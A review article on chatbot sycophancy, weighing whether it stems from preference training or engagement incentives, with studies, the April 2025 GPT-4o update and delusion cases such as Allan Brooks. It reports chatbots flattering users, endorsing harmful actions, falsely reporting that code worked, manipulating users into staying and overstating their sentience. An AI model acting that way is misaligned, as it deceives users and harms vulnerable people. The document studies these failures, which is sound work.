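# Chatbot sycophancy as an engagement harm: the case made by ethicists, HCI researchers and clinicians

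## What sycophancy is and why critics blame engagement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Researchers have measured it in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Many AI ethicists, clinicians and researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) argue that companies have a commercial reason to tolerate it, or even build it in, because people come back to a product that takes their side. Others think it is mainly a side effect of how developers train these systems. Whether sycophancy harms people is a separate question from whether it comes from the pursuit of engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. Unintended flattery could do serious harm, and a company could also use flattery to attract customers without hurting many of them.

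Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have decided to skip their sister's wedding because she still owes them $400, and asks whether this is fair. A sycophantic reply praises them for setting a boundary. A better one acknowledges that the unpaid loan is annoying, points out that missing the wedding may do far more harm than losing $400, and asks whether they have talked to her. Both replies are polite, but the first leaves out what the person needed to hear. Cheng and colleagues, who ran experiments on this kind of advice, call it social sycophancy when a chatbot affirms a user's actions, perspective or self-image. In the simpler case of sycophancy about facts, the chatbot gives a correct answer but backs down when the user doubts it.

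Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is often the right response, and a test that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

### The training account

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then add preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer. The chatbot then writes answers,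 the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference and passes it on to the chatbot, even if nobody wants flattery.

The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rating data, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. No feature shifted an answer's probability of being chosen by more than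 about six percentage points, though, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Training harder against the reward model behind Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Sharma and colleagues concluded that rater preferences were likely part of the cause.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that a slight preference among raters for agreement can produce a large change in a model's behaviour. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. If a model endorses a user's false belief half the time, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 55% of the time, the standard formula for turning such choices into scores gives the endorsement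 a reward about 0.2 higher. With β at 5, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the trained model endorses the false belief 73% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

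In the most recent work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, which has its own stake in the answer, measured how often people preferred the more agreeable reply. In Anthropic's rating data, the more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points. The lead was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the lead came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, roughly the kind in the skipped wedding example, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback teaches flattery therefore seems to depend largely on who gives it and what the developer asks them to judge.

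The same team found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This source of sycophancy has nothing to do with raters. Whether a chatbot keeps such a profile is a product decision, so this part of the problem cannot be attributed entirely to training.

### Three strengths of the incentive account

According to the incentive account, sycophancy exists or persists because companies gain when users like the product and return to it. Some supporters of this account make much stronger claims than others, and press coverage tends not to distinguish between them.

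The anthropologist Webb Keane makes the boldest claim, that companies design flattery to keep users. Quoted in Earth News Trending's *How chatbot design choices are fueling AI delusions* (2025), Keane called sycophancy "a strategy to produce this addictive behavior" and compared it to infinite scrolling, the social media feature that keeps adding content so that a page never ends. Calling sycophancy a strategy implies that somebody chose it, and the comparison to infinite scrolling does not show that. Showing it would take evidence of intent, such as an internal memo or an instruction to make the model more flattering because flattered users stay.

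A more moderate claim is that companies choose between candidate models by looking at user satisfaction and return visits, which tends to favor flattering models even if no one asks for flattery. Esben Kran, founder of the research firm Apart Research, comes close to this position. Kran told VentureBeat that both the incentives and the technology lead to sycophancy and that "there is no counter process to this". Kran also had a fear closer to Keane's view, that after the public outcry over an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, companies would learn to do the same thing less noticeably.

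Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar but more cautious argument. In a TechCrunch interview that BusinessGhana (2025) republished, he said companies have an incentive for engagement and that, to the extent users like sycophancy, this "indirectly gives them an incentive for it". He added that things users like in small doses often grow into behaviour they dislike. This complicates the incentive account, since a company that seeks approval for each reply may end up annoying its customers.

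The most cautious claim is that companies have little reason to remove something users enjoy. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the chatbot that affirmed them, and wrote that this "creates perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). This leaves open where sycophancy came from, so someone who fully accepts the training account could also agree with it.

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, often appears alongside these critics, but her comments carried by BusinessGhana are about harm to users and don't depend on the companies' motives. She said agreeability "becomes a psychological hook", especially powerful when people are lonely or distressed, and called it the opposite of good care.

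### How both accounts can be true

The training account explains how a model learns to flatter, and the incentive account explains why a company might collect feedback that teaches flattery, release the resulting model and leave it uncorrected. User ratings can connect the two. If a developer pays raters and tells them to check facts, the reward signal reflects those instructions, whereas a signal based on customers' thumbs-up clicks reflects what pleases them, which is probably close to what brings them back. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o update that it may have relied too heavily on such clicks.

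Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that feedback from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. Someone whose question contains a mistake may believe the mistake, and will then tend to favour the answer that repeats it. If the conjecture is right, a company could make its chatbot more flattering just by training it on its users' feedback.

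There is also evidence that sycophancy can arise without customers' clicks. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in Anthropic data that came from crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer, not from subscribers. The open question is how much commercial signals add to a tendency that would exist anyway, and companies hold most of the data that could answer it. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former US consumer-protection officials wanted companies to disclose whether they had run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions, to compare how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour affect retention, time spent and conversion to paid accounts. They also asked whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages.

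Company statements do not help much here. When part of the instructions for Meta's chatbot became public, a spokesperson said the aim was experiences that are "enjoyable and interesting for people", rather than engagement. Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend* asked whether there is a difference. From the outside there may not be, since people return to what they enjoy.

### Sycophancy as a dark pattern

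HCI researchers describe sycophancy as a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards what benefits the company at their own expense. The term dates from 2010 and originally covered interface tricks such as hard-to-find unsubscribe links. They argue that a flattering chatbot seems more likeable and trustworthy, so people stay longer, disclose more and pay more readily, while getting worse advice. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, said that the incentives behind social media's dark patterns have not changed, but that instead of echo chambers, chatbots pick up users' values and mirror them back.

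When software engineer Sean Goedecke called sycophancy a dark pattern, readers objected that nobody had designed it. He rejected that objection. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, the CDT's report of May 2026, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) define dark patterns from the user's perspective, so a pattern counts whether or not anyone intended it. They add that dark patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that design choices matter even when a particular reply comes from the model's statistics. This definition is reasonable, but it means that calling sycophancy a dark pattern is no evidence that a company wanted it.

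In their CDT report, Joshi and colleagues sort 37 dark patterns into five areas. One area, "User Autonomy Compromised for Engagement", covers endless follow-up suggestions, unpredictable rewards and game-like features such as daily streaks. They list sycophancy under a different area, "False Social and Emotional Connection", because agreement can strengthen a user's bond with the chatbot, although their summary mentions it under misleading information and two cross-references place it in the engagement section. In their scheme, sycophancy is linked to engagement indirectly, because flattery helps form an attachment that a company can then exploit for data, time or money. The report is conceptual and draws on earlier literature and illustrative examples, so it shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

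*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, with three language models judging the replies. It defines sycophancy as dishonesty, even slight, that reinforces the user's existing views. User retention, a separate category, means trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. Across 14 models, all now old, the judges found sycophancy in 13% of the relevant conversations and user retention in 77%. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest sycophancy rate, 1%, and a retention rate of 84%. Mistral 7B's rates were 32% and 93%.

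The two rates tend to rise together (the correlation is about 0.6 across the 14 models), but a model can clearly encourage users to see it as a friend without telling them they are right. Because the prompts were adversarial, the percentages are of little use for judging ordinary conversations. No one checked whether users stayed longer, so "retention" here refers to a style of reply. Kran and colleagues derived their categories mainly by analyzing the incentives of subscription businesses, so the benchmark is built on the incentive account and cannot confirm it.

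### Subscriptions and advertising

Those incentives are less straightforward than critics sometimes suggest. Under a flat subscription, someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day pays the same as someone who asks two questions, and costs the company far more in computing. The company wants the customer to renew but otherwise has no direct reason to want longer conversations. Flattery could still be profitable if it helps with renewals or persuades free users to upgrade. Companies also compete on user numbers. In 2025 Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its chatbot, against roughly 600 million for ChatGPT. All of this rewards companies for making chatbots that people like and return to, more than for long conversations.

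Advertising changes the economics of chatbots because each further exchange is another chance to show an ad. One of the specialists in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* said that companion chatbot providers have a dangerous incentive to make their products addictive if they profit more when people spend more time on them. Tangermann recalled in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads in ChatGPT a "last resort". OpenAI began testing them on 9 February 2026.

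Edwards (2026) reports in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* that Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the same day. Users have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, often because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. Hitzig argued in a New York Times essay that building advertising on this record creates a serious risk of manipulation, though Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself. The essay also cited Facebook's history as evidence that a company can abandon its early promises to users. If the CDT's researchers are right that flattery deepens attachment and that attached users disclose more, a flattering chatbot is worth more to its owner when it is funded by advertising than by subscriptions.

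Advertising revenue cannot be the original cause of sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues documented it in OpenAI's models in 2023, more than two years before ChatGPT carried an ad. Advertising could still make companies more willing to tolerate it. Kran warned in 2025 that sycophancy might rise once chatbots took up advertising and e-commerce.

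## Experiments on flattering advice and users' preference for it

Much of the experimental evidence on flattering advice comes from researchers at Stanford and their collaborators. They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then tested how this affects people and whether they like it.

### Measuring social sycophancy

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in a social encounter. A reply can preserve face by affirming the person or by not challenging them. Both are often just good manners, so a model's score is the share of its replies that preserve face minus the share of human replies that do.

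On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, against 22% for humans. They hedged instead of giving clear guidance in 84% (humans 21%) and accepted the user's framing of the situation in 88% (humans 60%). GPT-4o judged whether each reply did these things. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the author. Across both sets, the models protected the user's self-image, or "face", about 45 percentage points more often than people did.

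Part of that gap is harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a married woman with a baby asked how to be more confident when making friends. A human suggested a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek's model began by telling her that her feelings were completely normal. The benchmark counts that as validation, though many people would welcome it. Cheng and colleagues accept that whether such replies are appropriate depends on context.

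Their test of moral conflicts is harder to explain away. They took 1,591 Reddit disputes in which readers had sided with the author, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. The models then had to say, without hedging, whether the narrator of each version was at fault. A model that finds neither narrator at fault is siding with whoever is talking, whatever its moral standards. On average, the models did this in 48% of disputes.

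Individual models varied widely around that average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both sides in 15% of disputes, GPT-5 in 22% and GPT-4o in 40%. The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 49% to 68%. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that companies flatter to keep customers, since a developer gets no return visits from people who run its model on their own machines. But the open-weight models also differ in size and training, so the comparison is weak evidence about causes.

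Cheng and colleagues also looked for social sycophancy in datasets used for preference training. In 1,445 pairs of replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Hedging was also slightly more common in the preferred replies (58% compared with 54%). Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. The results support the view that preference training encourages validation and hedging, but raters' choices do not seem to explain why models so rarely question how a user describes a situation.

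Removing the behaviour is also difficult. When the researchers told models to be less validating where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction to every prompt or to none. Further training of a small Llama model substantially reduced validation and hedging but had little effect on framing. A company that leaves some flattery in place may therefore lack a good way to remove it, as well as a motive to do so.

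### Newer models and consumer apps

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), a connection for developers, while most people use an app or website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran parts of ELEPHANT both ways on four newer systems. Across all four kinds of social sycophancy combined, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 82% of cases in its consumer version and 64% through the API. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API, at 68%, than in its consumer version, at 61%. These are raw rates with no human baseline, so they can't be compared with the 45-point gap.

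The differences suggest that something companies add to the consumer product, such as hidden instructions to be warm, often makes flattery more common. Flattery would then be partly a product decision, as with the user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. Klem and Peters could not identify the feature responsible, and even instructions to sound friendly would not show that a company planned to increase use. They also describe an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, who held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models and looked for overt praise. GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

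### What flattering advice does to people

The Stanford group's experiments on people first appeared in a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds another experiment.

The study begins with a narrower measure than ELEPHANT's, the action endorsement rate. This is the share of replies that explicitly affirm what the user did or plans to do, counting only replies that explicitly affirm or reject it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, affirms the user's action in 30 replies, rejects it in 20 and takes no clear position in the other 50. Its rate is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%, although it affirmed the user in only 30% of all replies. The median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, but Cheng and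 colleagues report in the preprint that other ways of treating the unclear replies gave the same pattern.

They applied the measure to the same 11 models. On the advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the *Science* article gives the models' rate as "48% higher". This gap appears to be in percentage points, because the article's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. That would put the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead treats the *Science* article's overall figure of 49% as a relative increase, saying that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user.

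On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster, the models found the poster not at fault in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero because the dataset included only posts with that verdict. The Decoder cited a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The third dataset contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these, again counting only clear answers.

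In the first experiment on people, 804 participants read one of four disputes from Reddit and imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed. They then read either a reply from GPT-4o that cleared them or a rewritten version that said they were wrong. In a second experiment, which the preprint did not include, 801 people did the same, but some were told that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.

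The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply compared with the opposing one, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
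| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, while their intention to return was 13% higher. The effects on judgement were much larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people hold firmer views about conflicts they have lived through. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received the opposing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. This analysis was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than reporting a willingness to apologise.

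People trusted a reply more when they believed a human had written it, but the label did not significantly change how much the reply influenced them. A warmer or more neutral tone did not significantly change their judgements either. Participants also struggled to recognise flattery, and often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. One reason, according to Stanford University (2026), is that models rarely tell users outright that they are right. When someone asked about having pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

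### Flattery compared with condemnation

The live experiment compared two versions of GPT-4o with opposite instructions. One had to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and the design cannot show whether the flattering chatbot raised people's confidence or the critical one lowered it.

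No one established who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes disputes. Some participants presumably had little to apologise for. If so, the critical chatbot gave them bad advice.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no neutral condition. They say that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval, and that their flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Those are reasonable grounds for the design, but the study doesn't measure how much good a company would do by making its chatbot neutral. They also concede that Reddit's verdicts reflect a particular community, and report similar results using judgements from paid online workers. The participants were all in the United States, where norms about apology and bluntness may differ from those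 elsewhere.

Some of the same researchers have since run experiments with a neutral comparison. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), they created the neutral replies by having GPT-4o write a response and then removing validating language in a second pass. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed interpersonal conflicts. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This is not a failed replication of the *Science* study, which measured different outcomes: how right people thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship. But the result does make it more likely that condemnation produced part of the original effect.

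### Effects on relationships over three weeks

The social psychologist Anat Perry, who was not involved in the *Science* study, wrote a commentary that the journal published with it, *In defense of social friction* (2026). Perry is concerned about what people lose when advice comes without resistance. Myra Cheng, the study's lead author, similarly told Stanford University that chatbots make it easy to avoid friction with other people, and that this friction can be productive. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Perry's commentary for the idea that constant affirmation may change what people expect from friends and family, which they tested in their main experiment.

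Researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People usually prefer to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions, 5.51 against 5.70. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small.

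The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt no less understood by them and showed no significant loss of intellectual humility. They did not come to rate themselves more favourably than the average person, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The researchers chose topics where participants were considering something unwise, because flattery would matter most there. Effects in everyday use could therefore be smaller. The study lasted only three weeks, so it cannot rule out that effects could also build up over months or years. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users.

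### From preference to engagement

In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues write of sycophancy that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". Their evidence is a single rating, given after one session, of how likely participants were to use the chatbot again for similar questions, and no one observed whether they did. The comparison is a problem here too, because people may want to avoid a chatbot that has just called them morally unacceptable without being especially drawn to a flattering one.

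Ibrahim and colleagues provide a better test of preference. They let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose which one to keep talking to. Just under 55% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. The preference is clear, though 45% of participants chose one of the alternatives, and each trial lasted only three turns.

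The three-week experiment cannot show whether flattery increases use, because the researchers fixed the number of sessions and paid a bonus to people who completed them all. Dropout is the closest measure of whether people would return, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. Because the bonus gave people a separate reason to stay, this is only weak evidence against an effect on engagement, but it doesn't support one either.

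*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) did measure continued use, though for a different tactic. De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and two co-authors examined how six companion apps, including Replika and Character.ai, respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The apps replied with emotional manipulation to 37% of 1,200 such farewells. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others mentioned something interesting, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken.

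In controlled experiments with 3,300 US adults, manipulative replies to users' goodbyes increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it. Manipulation is therefore not clearly good for business, since it could prolong a conversation but later lose the company a customer.

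This is stronger behavioural evidence than a stated intention to return, but it concerns pressure to stay, which works differently from flattery. Someone who feels understood may be more willing to come back than someone who feels guilty or annoyed. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues recorded what the apps' chatbots wrote, and cannot show whether anyone at the companies intended it.

Even solid proof that flattery brings users back would not show that companies train models to flatter, or leave the problem unfixed, for that reason. Cheng and colleagues suggest that optimising for immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement, but their experiments did not test this. They changed the instructions given to a finished model, which shows how people react to flattery but not how commercial models came to flatter. A letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of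 sycophantic AI*, nonetheless credits the study with linking "model alignment strategies" to human behaviour, and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from studies of preference data, such as that by Sharma and colleagues.

The choice of models also limits the argument. Seven of the 11 were open-weight. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, so the problems with the April 2025 update cannot explain the study's endorsement rates. An A/B test in a live product could show whether flattery makes people use a chatbot more, and OpenAI can run such tests on its own users.

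## GPT-4o: company records, reported delusions and clinical cases

In April 2025, OpenAI ran A/B tests to choose between new versions of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The version it picked was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI has published an explanation, and its employees gave the New York Times a fuller one.

### The April 2025 update

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary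 reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. Some of the expert testers who tried it before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

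OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes one exchange in which a user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

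OpenAI's explanation fits the training account, since a badly weighted reward signal produced flattery that nobody asked for. But the new signal came from customers, whose approval also decided the release. This supports the moderate form of the incentive account, in which companies choose the version users respond to best and get flattery along with it.

### What employees told the New York Times

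Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure there. Four employees said users were more likely to return daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

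The return rates are important because OpenAI said in its post only that users liked the update. They are good evidence that the company chose a sycophantic model at least partly because people came back to it. But flattery may not have been what brought them back, because the candidate versions also differed in science, coding and "intuition". Neither account gives the size of the difference in return rates.

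Neither account supports the boldest claim, that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flattering. The company's most vocal users hated HH, and OpenAI dropped the update despite the embarrassment. But the March version it restored was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept the March version because going further back would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. A company can evidently tolerate flattery for reasons that have little to do with engagement.

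### Reports of delusions

Some users had much worse problems than excessive praise. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. In early May, Rolling Stone reported that people were losing loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies". In June, the New York Times reported that ChatGPT had told a man named Torres, who had no history of psychosis, that the world was built to contain him. In the passage that Longreads excerpted, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that to a company, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user". His remark illustrates the incentive account but isn't evidence about what any company decided.

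By November the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, including the teenager Adam Raine, whose parents have sued OpenAI. The Times searched for these cases, so the total is weak evidence of how common such crises are.

Some of the people affected were already ill. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts Rolling Stone's reporting on Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Taylor came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being he had met through ChatGPT. On 25 April he told the chatbot that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. Its replies appeared to encourage his anger at first and only later urged him to get help. Police shot and killed him the same day, after he reportedly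 charged at them with a knife.

OpenAI finished releasing HH that same day, so Taylor's delusions had almost certainly begun with an earlier version, as had the experiences described in the March emails. The faulty update therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### The case of Allan Brooks

The best-documented case began about a week after the rollback. The New York Times reconstructed it from the user's full chat history in an article republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video about it with his son. The conversation moved to physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", and its tone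 grew steadily more flattering.

That night Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world. Over the following days it told him that their new mathematics could break the encryption that protects global payments. The programs it wrote to test this made little headway, but it reported success. It urged him to warn the authorities and drafted messages for him to send to security agencies. When hardly anyone answered, it told him the reason was that his findings were too serious.

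Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days, skipping meals and losing sleep. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real. His delusion finally ended when he asked Google's Gemini, which put the chances that the discovery was real at close to zero.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, later analysed the transcript with automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and affirmation of his uniqueness in more than 90%. Without the same figures for ordinary conversations, it is hard to know how unusual this was. Adler's stronger point is that OpenAI could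 have detected the problem with its own tools. Brooks also wrote repeatedly to the company's support staff and, by Adler's account, got mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

It is unclear whether optimising for engagement explains Brooks's case. Within a week he had used up his free allowance and bought a $20 subscription, but the flat fee gave OpenAI no obvious reason to want 300 hours of conversation from one customer. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, speculated that the chatbot's cliffhangers might come from optimising for engagement, or from thrillers and film scripts in its training data. Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead at OpenAI, said that the company optimises for retention, not engagement, and wants people to return regularly but not to stay for hours. Critics would count return visits as engagement too, so she conceded part of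 their case.

The Times also gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. This suggests the problem wasn't unique to OpenAI's reward signals. But both models were continuing a conversation already full of ChatGPT's praise, so the test doesn't show that they would have responded this way from the start.

### What longer chat records show

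Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) later studied a larger set of records in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Nineteen people who said that chatbots had harmed them provided 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' definition. The most common form was a "reflective summary", where the chatbot restates what the user has said, often making it sound grander. Restating someone's point can also be ordinary good listening, so the percentage depends on a fairly broad definition of sycophancy.

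In the study, the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities, or ascribed great significance to the user's ideas. It is unclear whether these messages prolonged the conversations, because a user who is already absorbed will both write more and draw more extravagant replies. All 19 participants joined the study because they had been harmed, and there was no comparison group of unharmed heavy users.

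### What clinicians add

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in 2023, well before the press reports, that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, summarises his two reasons: a chat with an AI feels realistic, and the AI's workings are obscure enough to leave room for paranoia. Flattery, which was not central to his argument, became more prominent once clinicians could read what chatbots had written to their patients.

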